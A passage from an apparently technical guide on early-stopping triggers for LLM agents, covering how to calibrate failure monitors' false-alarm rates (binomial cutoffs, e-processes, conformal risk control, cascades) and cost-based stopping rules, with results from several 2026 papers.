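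*The Geometry of Reasoning Failure*, by Kazeev and Ustyuzhanin, applies selective prediction to the output of agents. It scores each passage of an agent's reasoning by how abstract or concrete it is, and a set of decision trees predicts failure from how this score changes over the course of the reasoning. The trees predicted failures of coding agents with an AUC of 0.89. On olympiad-style science problems, DeepSeek-V3.2 made five attempts, and using the score to reject weak ones raised accuracy from 58.2% to 68.0%. This was 39.5% of the gain possible from always knowing which attempt was right, which implies a ceiling of about 83%. At every level of coverage, the method was more accurate than a predictor using only length. But it gave negative results on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, and on reasoning by a smaller Qwen model. Five attempts also take more compute than one, so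 the method improves accuracy but doesn't save compute.

### Alarms become less reliable as the agent improves

How often a trigger's alarms are correct depends on how often the agent fails, as well as on the trigger's error rates. Suppose the company in the running example moves to an agent that solves 90% of its tasks, and the trigger still stops 5% of good runs and 40% of failing ones.

| | Agent solves 60% | Agent solves 90% |
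|---|---|---|
| Good runs stopped | 30 of 600 | 45 of 900 |
| Failing runs stopped | 160 of 400 | 40 of 100 |
| Coverage | 81% | 91.5% |
| Failure rate without the trigger | 40% | 10% |
| Selective risk | 29.6% | 6.6% |
| Correct alarms | 160 of 190 (84%) | 40 of 85 (47%) |

With the better agent, most alarms are mistakes. The reason is easiest to see in odds:

$$\frac{\text{correct alarms}}{\text{false alarms}} = \frac{\text{failure capture}}{\text{false-alarm rate}} \times \frac{\text{failing runs}}{\text{good runs}}.$$

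The first factor is 8 for both agents. The second falls from 2/3 to 1/9, so the odds that an alarm is correct fall from 5.3 to 0.89. With these error rates, an alarm is more likely to be wrong than right once the agent solves more than eight in nine tasks. For 84% of alarms to be correct again, with 40% of failures still caught, the trigger could stop only about 0.8% of good runs instead of 5%.

Published results show a similar decline. In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) built FailFast, a monitor with 0.6 billion parameters that reads the task description and the last eight steps of a coding run. They trained it on runs by Qwen3.6-27B and tested it on recorded runs by several agents on SWE-bench Verified, the same set of GitHub issues that Liang and colleagues used. At a target false-alarm rate of 5%, its alarms were correct 88.2% of the time for Qwen3.5-9B, which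 solved 48% of the tasks, and 76.1% of the time for Qwen3.6-27B, which solved 67%. The monitor also caught fewer of the larger model's failures (30.5% against 34.7%). If it had caught 34.7% for both models, about 78% of its alarms for the larger one would have been correct, so most of the drop comes from that model's higher success rate.

For Gemini 3 Flash, which solved about as many tasks as Qwen3.6-27B, the monitor caught only 22.7% of failures at the same target, and 69.8% of its alarms were correct. When Wang and colleagues relaxed the target to 25%, the share of correct alarms fell to 46.8%. An operator who upgrades the agent should therefore recompute this share, even if the monitor's error rates seem not to have worsened. This matters most when a person receives the stopped runs, because someone who finds that half of them were going well may start to ignore the alarms.

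### Why AUC doesn't determine the operating point

A trigger that may stop at most 5% of good runs uses only one end of the score distribution. AUC also depends on how the predictor orders runs far from the threshold, which doesn't affect which runs the trigger stops.

Two predictors with the same AUC can differ greatly as triggers. For example, one predictor might identify 40% of failures with certainty and rank all other runs at random, while another identifies 40% of successes with certainty and ranks all other runs at random. If each is read once per run, both have an AUC of 0.70. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the first catches 43% of failures and the second about 8%. In the running example, each would stop 30 good runs, but the first would also stop 172 failing ones and the second only 33. The second predictor is therefore a poor trigger, though it would be better for deciding which results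 to accept without review.

Liang and colleagues report a real pair of this kind, which behaved differently despite almost identical tier AUCs. On SWE-bench Verified runs by GPT-5.6 Luna, their small monitor had an AUC of 0.622 and the judge GPT-5.6 Terra had one of 0.623. They set a separate threshold for each, using the same earlier runs and a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%. On 425 new runs, the monitor stopped 1.0% of good runs and 5.0% of failing ones, while the judge stopped 10.5% of good runs and 24.4% of failing ones. Coverage was 98% with the monitor and 86% with the judge. Selective risk was 28.0% with no trigger, 27.2% with the monitor and 24.7% with the judge.

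### What the curve leaves out

The main limitation that *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) lists for using risk-coverage curves with agents is that the curves ignore the consequences of stopping midway, including partial work and irreversible actions. In the running example, stopping 190 runs cuts coverage by 19% but spending by only 9.5%, from $1,000 to $905, because those runs had already used $95.

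The curve also doesn't show when the trigger stops a run. Wang and colleagues compared FailFast with a control that uses only the number of steps. On Qwen3.5-9B, with a target of 5%, both stopped 20.4% of runs, and 88.2% of the stops were correct. They therefore share the same point on a risk-coverage plot, with coverage of 79.6% and selective risk of about 42%. But FailFast saved 15.7% of the agent's tokens and the control only 10.9%, because the control stopped runs later.

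Savings may also depend on a handful of runs. On SWE-bench Verified, the monitor built by Liang and colleagues correctly stopped eight failing runs by GPT-5.6 Luna. The median saving was 64.5% of a run's full cost. Three of the eight runs accounted for 65.8% of the money saved, so the total could easily have been quite different on another set of tasks.

A risk-coverage curve needs one score per run, but an agent monitor produces one per check. Pooling all the checks is as misleading here as it is for AUC, and Lin and colleagues found that it hid overconfidence that appeared only late in runs. Plotting a separate curve for each check avoids this, but each curve includes only the runs still in progress at that check.

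Neither method describes the trigger as a whole. If a trigger stops a run the first time a failure score reaches a threshold, the right score for the run is its highest failure score over all checks. Liang and colleagues set their threshold using this maximum. A longer run has more chances to produce a high score, so the maximum partly measures length. With the same threshold, their monitor stopped 1.0% of GPT-5.6 Luna's good runs on SWE-bench Verified but 27.8% on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of coding tasks, even though the tier AUC was nearly the same (0.622 and 0.614).

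Successful runs had a median of 13 steps on SWE-bench Verified and 16 on SWE-bench Pro, so a typical successful run was checked three times on Verified and four times on Pro. Liang and colleagues suggest that the extra length contributed to the increase, along with a shift in the scores of successful runs. One more check seems unlikely to explain most of an increase this large, so the shift in scores probably mattered more. FailFast reduces the influence of a single high score by waiting until enough scores, in total or in a row, have exceeded its cutoff.

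### Plotting accuracy against time and tokens

Baidya, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *When Evidence is Sparse*, plot accuracy against earliness instead, because the moment of stopping matters. They treat an alarm as a prediction that the run will fail, and no alarm as a prediction that it will succeed. Accuracy is the share of runs predicted correctly. Earliness is the fraction of the run completed when the alarm fires, averaged over the runs with an alarm, so lower values are better. Each setting of the trigger gives one point on the plot. They summarise the points with hypervolume, the area of the plot containing all results that are both less accurate and later than at least one of the points.

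The two measures tend to conflict because clear signs of failure come late. Baidya and colleagues took failed runs and conversations from five datasets and had three language models rate, in hindsight, how relevant each turn was to the failure. The models rated only 4.7% to 11.3% of turns as highly relevant, and the first of these came, on average, 59% to 84% of the way through. People who rated 50 of the runs found the same pattern. A trigger can fire earlier by using weaker evidence, but it will be somewhat less accurate.

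On the text game ALFWorld, a large language model used as the monitor had the highest accuracy, 0.966, against 0.943 for Baidya and colleagues' trained trigger. But the trigger had the larger hypervolume, 0.896 against 0.846, because it offered better trade-offs between accuracy and delay. Across all five datasets, its hypervolume was 3% to 42% larger than that of the earlier methods they tested.

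Earliness is an imperfect guide to savings. A trigger that fires on very few runs can have excellent earliness and save almost nothing, so Baidya and colleagues also checked how many failures each method caught. Skipping half the steps also doesn't mean saving half the cost, because later steps are more expensive if a coding agent rereads its growing history at every step.

Plotting the share of tasks solved against tokens used avoids both problems. The points below come from Wang and colleagues' results for FailFast on Qwen3.6-27B. The share solved is calculated from their alarm figures, assuming nobody resumes a stopped run.

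| Target false-alarm rate | Runs stopped | Correct alarms | Tasks solved | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trigger | 0% | – | 66.6% | 100% |
| 5% | 13.4% | 76.1% | 63.4% | 79.6% |
| 10% | 21.8% | 69.7% | 60.0% | 72.0% |
| 15% | 29.2% | 66.4% | 56.8% | 62.5% |
| 20% | 34.0% | 61.8% | 53.6% | 55.1% |
| 25% | 38.8% | 58.8% | 50.6% | 51.0% |

Wang and colleagues chose these thresholds on the same runs they report, although a check that kept the tasks separate gave nearly identical results. Their token figures leave out the monitor's own computation, which they estimate at 0.1% to 0.6% of the agent's.

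The first step down the table, to the 5% target, saves by far the most tokens for each point of solved tasks lost. It reduces token use by 20.4% and the share of tasks solved by 3.2 percentage points, a saving of about 6.4 points of tokens for each point lost. Moving from a 20% target to 25% saves only 1.4 points of tokens for each point lost. The plot also separates triggers that a risk-coverage curve would place close together. At the 5% target, Wang and colleagues' version of AgentStop, adapted to check at every step, also left 63.4% of tasks solved, but the agent used 87.5% of the tokens instead of 79.6%.

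## Setting the threshold when a run is checked many times

A good run has to pass every check, so small error rates add up. Suppose a trigger checks each run twenty times, each check would stop 1% of good runs, and the errors are independent. The trigger then stops $1-0.99^{20}$, or 18%, of good runs. In the running example this is 109 of the 600 good runs, compared with six for a single check.

In practice the errors of different checks overlap to an unknown extent. An operator could plan for the worst case, no overlap, by limiting each check to a 0.25% false-alarm rate, which keeps the total at or below 5%. But when the overlap is large, the total falls far below 5%, so the limit is stricter than necessary. Confirming a 0.25% rate with 95% confidence also takes nearly 1,200 successful past runs with no false alarms.

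A guarantee that holds for each check doesn't automatically hold for the whole run. In *From Debate to Decision*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) had three language models debate multiple-choice questions for four rounds, and after each round a program listed the answers that were still plausible. At any round chosen in advance, the list contains the right answer with a stated probability. The guarantee doesn't cover the obvious rule of stopping at the first round with only one answer left, because which round that is depends on how the debate goes.

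The methods below set a cutoff for the whole run. They take the tolerable false-alarm rate as given, although an operator may prefer to derive it from costs.

### Calibrating on each run's highest score

The simplest method is to record the highest failure score from each past run that succeeded. The trigger's false-alarm rate on those runs is the share whose highest score reaches the cutoff, regardless of how long the runs are or how correlated their scores are from step to step. For a target of 5%, the operator sets the cutoff just high enough that no more than 5% of the highest scores reach it.

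Liang and colleagues used 90 successful runs for the GPT agent and 76 for the Claude agent. With 90 runs, the cutoff may stop at most four of them. The checks have to follow the same schedule in calibration and in live use, since extra checks can only raise a run's maximum score. The method also works for a trigger that waits for two high scores in a row, if the operator takes the lower score of each neighbouring pair and then uses the highest of these.

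The false-alarm rate is an average over the mix of runs the operator calibrated on. The 76 Claude runs came from two benchmarks, 51 from SWE-bench Verified and 25 from SWE-bench Pro. With the cutoff calibrated on these runs, the main StopLoss monitor stopped no runs on Verified, good or failing, and 8.4% of good runs on Pro. The cutoff was apparently too high for one set of tasks and too low for the other. An operator with distinct kinds of tasks could calibrate each kind separately, if each has enough successful runs.

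A monitor whose scores take only a few distinct values can end up never raising an alarm. Huang and colleagues tested 48 monitors with a coarse set of risk levels, calibrated for a false-alarm rate of 10%. Of these, 25 never raised an alarm on any test run, including all 12 for WebArena, a web-navigation benchmark. So many successful runs had reached the highest risk level that stopping at that level would have broken the 10% limit, and there was no higher level. A rounding error had originally hidden the problem for several monitors by letting tied scores trigger alarms.

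### Allowing for luck in the calibration runs

A cutoff that stops four of 90 past runs has a false-alarm rate of 4.4% on those runs, but they are only a sample. If no scores are tied, there is about a 53% chance that the true rate is above 5%.

Sadhuka and colleagues correct for this in E-valuator. The user chooses a false-alarm rate $\alpha$ and a small probability $\delta$ that the calibration runs happen to mislead. The procedure sorts the $n$ maxima from lowest to highest and uses the $k$-th as the cutoff, where

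$$k = \min\{\,j : \Pr[\text{Binomial}(n,\,1-\alpha) \ge j] \le \delta\,\}.$$

The trigger fires when a score exceeds this cutoff.

To see why the procedure works, let $q$ be the score that the maximum exceeds in exactly a share $\alpha$ of all good runs. Any cutoff at or above $q$ is safe. The procedure's cutoff, the $k$-th lowest of the $n$ past maxima, is below $q$ only if at least $k$ of those maxima are. Each is below $q$ with probability $1-\alpha$, so the number below $q$ follows a binomial distribution, and the procedure chooses $k$ large enough that the probability of $k$ or more is at most $\delta$. The proof requires the past good runs to be independent draws from the same source as future ones, but it assumes nothing about how scores within a run depend on each other.

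Even the most cautious choice, the highest maximum, fails if all $n$ past maxima happen to be below $q$, which has probability $(1-\alpha)^n$. The procedure therefore needs

$$n \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-\alpha)}$$

successful runs, or 59 when both $\alpha$ and $\delta$ are 5%. With fewer, it sets an infinite cutoff and the trigger never fires. From 59 to 92 successes, the cutoff is the highest maximum, so it stops none of the past good runs. It may stop one of them from 93 successes, and four from 181.

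The chance of stopping a good run is at most $\alpha+\delta$, accounting for randomness in both the calibration and the next run. In their experiments, Sadhuka and colleagues set $\alpha$ to nine tenths of the overall target and $\delta$ to one tenth. With an overall target of 5%, this requires 116 successes.

### Accumulating evidence over a run

The binomial cutoff works with any score, including a bad one, so Sadhuka and colleagues also designed a better score. A verifier's latest score may ignore what its earlier scores revealed. They instead use the whole sequence $S_1,\dots,S_t$ and ask how much more likely it is in a failing run than in a successful one:

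$$M_t = \frac{p_0(S_1,\dots,S_t)}{p_1(S_1,\dots,S_t)} = \frac{1-g_t}{g_t}\times\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}.$$

Here $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the probability densities for failing and successful runs, $g_t$ is the predicted chance of success given the scores so far, and $\pi$ is the share of all runs that succeed. The right-hand side follows from Bayes' rule, so an ordinary classifier can estimate the ratio. Sadhuka and colleagues fit a separate logistic regression for each step, using past runs that reached that step. If 60% of runs succeed and the classifier gives the current run a 20% chance of success, the odds of failure are 4 and the prior odds of success are 1.5, so the ratio is $4 \times 1.5 = 6$.

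The exact ratio starts at 1 and, in a good run, stays at 1 on average. Suppose the next score is low in 20% of good runs and 60% of failing ones. A low score then multiplies the ratio by 3, and a high score multiplies it by 0.5. The average multiplier is $0.2\times3+0.8\times0.5=1$ in a good run and $0.6\times3+0.4\times0.5=2$ in a failing run. In a good run the ratio is therefore a test martingale, which is a non-negative quantity that starts at 1 and whose expected next value always equals its present value. The slightly broader term e-process covers any non-negative process that never exceeds some test martingale.

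Ville's inequality, which dates from 1939, limits how often a test martingale ever becomes large:

$$\Pr[M_t \ge 1/\alpha \text{ at any } t] \le \alpha.$$

A trigger that fires when the likelihood ratio of failure to success reaches 20 stops at most 5% of good runs, regardless of the number of checks and without any calibration runs. On good runs, the ratio behaves like the money of gamblers who each bring $1 to a fair game and leave if they reach $20. They leave with no more than $1 on average, and if more than 5% of them reached $20, their money alone would push the average above $1. When 60% of runs succeed, the trigger fires once the predicted probability of success falls to about 0.07.

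The argument holds only for the exact ratio. If the classifier tends to underestimate the chances of good runs, the estimated ratio drifts upwards in those runs and crosses 20 too often. Sadhuka and colleagues found that a variant of this rule, which also lowers the cutoff at random at the last step, exceeded its false-alarm limit on four of six datasets. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, found that the cutoff $1/\alpha$ missed its targets of 5% and 10% on maths solutions by a Mistral model. E-valuator therefore uses the estimated ratio only as a score, and sets its cutoff by the binomial method on runs not used to fit the classifiers. An inaccurate ratio then makes the trigger catch fewer failures but doesn't break the limit on false alarms.

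*Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026) presents a way to stop a model's reasoning about a single question without calibration runs. The method tracks two e-processes. One rises as the intermediate answers settle and ends the reasoning with an answer, and the other ends it with an abstention.

Sadhuka and colleagues tested E-valuator on three maths and three question-answering datasets. The agents were two tool-calling systems, Aviary and OctoTools, and Claude Sonnet 4 reasoning step by step. The verifiers were weak, with AUCs between 0.59 and 0.70. E-valuator stayed within its false-alarm limit on every dataset. The results below are for HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, with a false-alarm limit of 40%.

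| Method | Good runs stopped | Failing runs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verifier score, stopping below 0.4 | 60% | 84% |
| Raw verifier score with the binomial cutoff | 12% | 36% |
| E-valuator: evidence ratio with the binomial cutoff | 31% | 78% |

The evidence ratio makes much better use of the allowance here, but few operators would tolerate losing 31% of good runs. The savings were also modest. On MATH, a set of competition problems, E-valuator cut token use to 84% of the original, but accuracy fell from 57% to 49%, so tokens used per correct answer fell by only about 2%. In the best case reported, it kept 90% of the original accuracy with 80% of the tokens.

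Schirmer and colleagues compared E-valuator with single cutoffs on the raw verifier score. On maths solutions by Claude Haiku 4.5 and a Mistral model, a single cutoff with a high-confidence guarantee caught about as many wrong answers as E-valuator with the binomial cutoff, and caught them earlier, around halfway through. Sadhuka and colleagues had found E-valuator better on both counts. The difference may come from the verifiers. Schirmer and colleagues used a strong one, which caught over 90% of the Mistral model's wrong answers at a 30% limit, and a strong verifier's latest score may already contain most of the information in its earlier ones. Neither study included coding agents, so anyone operating one should compare the raw score with the evidence ratio on their own runs.

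### A separate cutoff for each round

With a single cutoff, a failure score of 0.9 has the same effect at round one as at round six, although the early score may be much less reliable. The cascade built by Ruan and colleagues avoids this by using a separate cutoff at each of its six gates.

They set each gate with a Clopper–Pearson bound, which uses the same binomial reasoning as E-valuator but applies it to one round at a time. Suppose 100 good calibration runs are still going at some round, and 98 of them pass a proposed cutoff. The true pass rate could be lower. If it were 93.8%, at least 98 of 100 runs would still pass 5% of the time, so 93.8% is the lower bound at 95% confidence. The cutoff is therefore acceptable for a gate that must pass 90% of good runs, but not for one that must pass 95%.

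The required pass rate of each gate is its budget, and a search decides how to divide the risk among the gates:

1. Divide the tasks into a calibration set (20%), a validation set (20%) and a test set (60%), keeping all attempts at the same task together.
2. List every combination of six budgets drawn from 85%, 90%, 95%, 98%, 99% and 100%, where 100% switches a gate off. There are 46,656 combinations.
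3. For each combination, set the six cutoffs on the calibration set, then replay the whole cascade on the validation set and record its savings and the share of good runs that survive every gate.
4. Discard every combination whose success retention is less than the target plus two percentage points. Of those left, choose the one that saves the most.

The search can concentrate the risk in the rounds where the probe becomes accurate, which differ by model and environment. With a retention target of 90%, the cascade's best results were saving 60.2% of generated tokens in TextCraft, with Qwen-2.5-7B, and 54.9% in WebShop, with Qwen3-1.7B. The best single gate saved 40.1% and 8.3%. Across the six pairings of model and environment, the cascade saved 1.5 to 8.8 times as much as the best single gate. The ratio was largest for Llama-3.2-3B in WebShop, where the cascade saved 24.7% and the best single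 gate saved 2.8%. With a target of 95%, the two best cascades saved 45.0% and 41.5%.

Giving all six gates the same budget saved at most 8.3% and often nothing. This is probably because equal budgets must be very strict to meet the overall target, and a gate turns off when the calibration set has too few good runs to support its budget.

The two-point margin in step 4 matters because the combination chosen from 46,656 probably did well on the validation set partly by chance. Ruan and colleagues repeated the whole procedure with 20 random divisions of the tasks for Qwen-2.5-7B in TextCraft. At a target of 95%, the chosen cascade missed the target on the test set in 10 of the 20 divisions without the margin, and in one with it. The margin reduced savings by about ten points. At other targets, the cascade still missed in up to four of the 20 divisions with the margin. In the main results, average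 retention was always within 2.4 points of its target, but an operator divides the tasks only once and may get a division in which the cascade misses the target.

To get a formal guarantee, the operator freezes the chosen cascade and replays it on new runs that weren't used to design it. The guarantee then holds no matter how many combinations the search tried. The operator deploys the cascade only if the Clopper–Pearson bound on its overall retention meets the target, and otherwise stops no runs. Certifying a retention of $\rho$ with 95% confidence takes at least $\ln 0.05/\ln\rho$ successful runs, which is 149 for 98% retention and 299 for 99%. An agent that succeeds 60% of the time would need about 250 attempts to produce 149 successes and about 500 to produce 299.

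These numbers are minimums that assume the cascade stops none of the new good runs. If it stops one, certifying 98% takes 236 successes. The savings reported above come from cascades chosen with the margin, and those cascades would be difficult to certify. With 114 successes, a cascade can be certified for 90% retention only if it stops five or fewer of them. A cascade whose true retention is 90% would almost always fail, and one whose true retention is 95% would pass only about half the time. An operator who needs a certificate for 90% should therefore design for higher retention and accept smaller savings.

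The binomial calculation also assumes that successful runs are independent. But repeated attempts at the same task, such as those in Ruan and colleagues' data, tend to succeed or fail together. So 149 successes on 149 different tasks are better evidence for a certificate than 149 successes on 20 tasks.

The cascade's thresholds become very cautious when successes are scarce. In the household game ALFWorld, Qwen3-1.7B succeeded in 106 of 477 attempts. With a target of retaining 95% of successes, its cascade retained 97.4% on average but saved only 2.4% of tokens.

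### Conformal risk control and Learn then Test

Conformal risk control sets a cutoff with a weaker guarantee, and needs fewer runs. In the version that Schirmer and colleagues use, the operator counts the number $m$ of the $n$ past good runs that a cutoff would stop, and accepts the cutoff if

$$\frac{m+1}{n+1} \le \epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ is the tolerated false-alarm rate. The added 1 stands for the next run, which might be a false alarm too. Among acceptable cutoffs, the operator chooses the one that stops the most runs. With a 5% limit, 19 successes are enough to set a cutoff. With fewer, no cutoff is acceptable and the trigger stays off.

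The method guarantees that false-alarm rates average at most 5% across many operators who each set a cutoff from their own calibration runs, but some operators would have 3% and others 8%. The binomial cutoff instead gives each operator a 95% chance of being at or below the limit. The table shows how many past good runs each method may stop when the limit is 5%.

| Successful past runs | Plain quantile of maxima | Conformal risk control | Binomial cutoff |
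|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2 | 1 | Trigger off |
| 90 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 200 | 10 | 9 | 4 |

With 90 runs, the chance that the true false-alarm rate is above 5% is 53% for the plain quantile, 34% for conformal risk control and 1% for the binomial cutoff.

Ruan and colleagues compared the two kinds of guarantee for a single gate at round one that should have passed 95% of good runs. Cutoffs with the average guarantee passed 93.3% for Llama-3.2-3B, 94.0% for Qwen3-1.7B and 95.4% for Qwen-2.5-7B, while the Clopper–Pearson cutoffs passed 96.6% to 97.7%. These figures are averages over 20 divisions of the tasks, so the average guarantee should have kept all three at 95% or more. The shortfall may be noise, since every division reuses the same runs. The guarantee also assumes that runs are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling past and future runs together would make no statistical difference, and repeated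 attempts at the same task may violate this assumption. None of the guarantees here hold if the agent or type of task changes.

Conformal risk control can also limit other kinds of loss. *CORA* (2026) uses it to limit how often an agent that operates a mobile phone carries out harmful actions. According to *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (2026), the loss must be bounded and move in only one direction as the threshold changes. The false-alarm rate meets this condition, since a stricter trigger can only stop more good runs. Selective risk doesn't meet it because it can both rise and fall as coverage grows, as in the ten-run example of a risk-coverage curve, where it rose from 17% to 29% and then fell to 25%.

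Learn then Test, a method by Anastasios Angelopoulos, Stephen Bates and colleagues, removes that condition. The operator lists candidate settings of the trigger in advance. For each setting, a statistical test on past runs calculates how likely results as good as those observed would be if the setting's true error rate were above the limit. The operator keeps the settings for which this probability is very low, after correcting for the number of tests, and can use whichever of them saves the most. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every setting kept meets the limit. If no setting passes, the trigger stays off.

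The correction can greatly increase the number of successes needed. The simplest one divides $\delta$ by the number of settings. Testing all 46,656 of Ruan and colleagues' combinations this way would take at least 268 successes to establish 95% retention, while certifying one chosen combination on fresh runs takes 59. When the settings have a natural order, the operator can instead test them from the most cautious to the least and stop at the first setting that fails, which needs no correction. *Conformal Thinking* (2026) has more than one threshold to set, because it ends a model's reasoning either when the answer looks reliable or when the problem looks unsolvable within the budget. Its guarantee is probabilistic, since a finite calibration set can't reveal the true risk.

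An operator who wants to limit selective risk should check whether they can accept the number of runs that the limit would force them to stop. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) gives the minimum share of cases that a system must decline. If the agent fails on a share $\mu$ of its runs and the limit is $\alpha$, the trigger must stop at least $(\mu-\alpha)/(1-\alpha)$ of all runs, however good its predictor is. For example, if an agent fails 40% of the time, the trigger must stop at least a third of its runs to bring selective risk down to 10%.

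A new deployment may have no past runs. In this case, *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) collects evidence across a stream of tasks. It gives each candidate threshold an e-process that grows when the outputs that threshold would have accepted fail less often than the limit allows. The system releases nothing until one threshold has enough evidence. Until then, a verifier must judge every output, including those the system holds back, so an agent would have to finish all its runs.

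### Learned stopping rules

All these methods fire when a score crosses a threshold, but a trigger could instead learn when to fire. Baidya and colleagues trained such a trigger, α-STOP, which uses the current failure prediction, the evidence from individual turns, the time elapsed and a numerical summary of the conversation so far. It first learns to imitate a threshold tuned on past runs, then improves by reinforcement learning, with a reward that increases with the accuracy of the final prediction and decreases with delay. A number between 0 and 1 sets how much accuracy counts relative to speed, and the operator can change it at any time without retraining. This number is also called α, but it is unrelated to a false-alarm rate.

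Baidya and colleagues also applied a plain threshold to the same failure predictor. This table gives the hypervolume, their combined measure of accuracy and earliness.

| Dataset | Plain threshold | α-STOP | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer support | 0.694 | 0.734 | 6% |
| Appointment booking | 0.511 | 0.584 | 14% |
| Persuasion | 0.675 | 0.757 | 12% |
| AppWorld (agent using apps) | 0.712 | 0.744 | 4% |
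| ALFWorld (agent in a text game) | 0.887 | 0.896 | 1% |

α-STOP's gains over the plain threshold are smallest on the two datasets with agents. Its gains over earlier learned triggers are much larger, but they are weak evidence of an advantage because the plain threshold also beat all of those triggers on every dataset.

Part of the gain also comes from α-STOP's extra inputs. When Baidya and colleagues restricted α-STOP to the failure prediction and the time elapsed, its hypervolume on the appointment-booking data fell to 0.408, below the plain threshold's 0.511. An operator with a good predictor may therefore gain more by adding inputs to the predictor than by replacing the threshold.

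α-STOP has no guaranteed false-alarm rate, and its reward treats a false alarm and a missed failure as equally bad. It also has no built-in rule for staying off when training data are scarce. An operator could add a guarantee by freezing the learned rule at several values of α and applying Learn then Test to successful runs it has never seen.

### Choosing a method

The binomial cutoff on maxima is a sensible default if the operator has at least a couple of hundred successful runs on different tasks. It is simple, works with any score, and its guarantee applies to the one trigger the operator will use. The cascade is worth the extra work when the predictor's accuracy varies greatly between rounds, which is where it most outperformed a single gate. The minimums below are for a false-alarm limit of 5% and, where the method has a confidence level, 95% confidence.

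| Method | What it limits | Successful runs needed | With too few runs | Suitable when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain quantile of maxima | False alarms among the past runs only | No formal minimum | The cutoff is unreliable | Trying out a trigger whose false alarms cost little |
| Conformal risk control | The false-alarm rate, averaged over possible calibration sets | 19 | The trigger stays off | Successes are scarce, or the operator recalibrates often |
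| Binomial cutoff on maxima | The false-alarm rate, with stated confidence | 59 | The trigger stays off | The operator has to keep a promise about one trigger |
| Evidence ratio with the binomial cutoff | The same | 59, plus separate runs to fit the ratio | The trigger stays off | Each score is weak, but several together are informative |
| Evidence ratio with the cutoff $1/\alpha$ | The false-alarm rate, if the ratio is exact | None for the cutoff | The ratio is inaccurate and the limit may fail | The ratio is known very accurately |
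| Cascade with a margin | No formal limit on the whole run, though retention stayed near its target in tests | Enough to calibrate the gates and run the search | Gates switch off | Accuracy differs greatly between rounds |
| Cascade with a certificate | The false-alarm rate, with stated confidence | 59 new ones, more if the cascade stops any | The trigger stays off | The same, and the operator needs a guarantee |
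| Learn then Test | Any chosen error rate, with stated confidence | 59 for one setting, usually more for several | The trigger stays off | The limit is on selective risk, or there are several settings to choose |
| α-STOP | Nothing | Enough to train a predictor and a stopping rule | No built-in safeguard | Early warning matters more than a guaranteed limit |

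## Working out what a false alarm costs

A 5% limit on false alarms is usually a guess about how many good runs an operator is willing to lose. An operator who knows roughly what a solved task is worth can calculate a cutoff instead.

### The simplest rule

Suppose a solved task is worth $V$, the agent needs another $c$ on average to finish the run, and the run will succeed with probability $p$. Finishing is then worth $pV - c$ on average. Halting is worth nothing, as long as nobody takes over the task and a failed result does no harm. The operator should therefore halt when

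$$p < \frac{c}{V}.$$

In the running example, a solved task is worth $10 and the second half of a run costs $0.50, so the cutoff halfway through is a 5% chance of success. The cutoff is 10% at the start, when $1 is left to spend, and 1% when $0.10 is left. A run with a 7% chance of success is worth stopping at the start but not halfway through.

Counting alarms gives the same result. A correct stop halfway through saves $0.50. A false alarm also saves $0.50 but loses $10, so its net cost is $9.50, as much as 19 correct stops save. Stopping runs halfway through therefore pays only if more than 95% of the alarms are correct.

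Few triggers are that accurate. At the strictest setting Wang and colleagues tested, FailFast's alarms were correct 88.2% of the time for one agent and 76.1% for another. If nobody retries the stopped tasks, those alarms save more than they lose only when a solved task is worth less than about 8.5 times the average remaining cost for the first agent, or 4.2 times for the second. Real tasks can easily be worth more than that. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) measured average costs of $0.10 to $0.55 per attempt for four agent configurations on 300 tasks. If $V$ is $10, an operator should stop these agents at the start only if their chance of success is below 1% to 5.5%, depending on the agent's cost.

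The remaining cost $c$ is easy to underestimate because failing runs tend to be longer. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) compared many agent setups on one software task and found a median of 181,806 input tokens for failed runs and 81,510 for completed runs. Nearly all runs near the cutoff fail, so the operator should estimate $c$ mainly from failed runs.

Money already spent doesn't appear in the rule because it is gone whether the agent stops or continues. Suppose a run on a task worth $10 has already cost $9, needs another $0.50 and has a 6% chance of success. The agent should continue, even though the run has cost nearly as much as the task is worth, because the remaining $0.50 buys a 6% chance of $10, which is worth $0.60. If the chance were 4%, it would be worth only $0.40, and the agent should stop despite the $9 already spent. Past spending matters only as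 evidence about the chance of success, and if expensive runs fail more often, the predictor should already have lowered $p$.

A halted run may also have some value, for example if the code written so far already passes the tests. *Serve Now or Improve Later?* (2026) accounts for this by comparing the chance of a correct answer and the remaining cost for stopping and for continuing. In the rule, $p$ then becomes the increase in the chance of success from continuing, and $c$ becomes the extra cost.

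### Why the rule needs accurate probabilities

The $c/V$ rule needs calibrated probabilities, whereas a false-alarm quota needs only a ranking. If every predicted chance of success were half the true one, a trigger with a cutoff of 0.05 would stop runs whose true chance was up to 0.10.

Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) found this difference in *Knowing When to Quit*, which studied language models that reason through maths problems without using tools. After every token, a probe on the model's hidden state estimated the chance that the final answer would be right, and the model gave up when the estimate fell below a cutoff. When they chose the cutoff so that the model abandoned a set share of problems, squaring every estimate or taking its square root did not change the results. But when the cutoff had to represent the value of giving up, they first had to correct the estimates, which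 were somewhat miscalibrated for every model and dataset. They used isotonic regression, which fits a curve from scores to observed success rates that never falls as the score rises.

StopLoss shows how far a failure score can be from the true probability of failure. Liang and colleagues stopped GPT-5.6 Luna's runs when the score reached 0.876. Read as a probability, that score means a chance of success of at most 12.4%, but on SWE-bench Pro, 40 of the 70 stopped runs (57%) would have passed. An operator who used the score directly in the $c/V$ rule would have stopped many runs that were going to pass, believing they were almost certain to fail.

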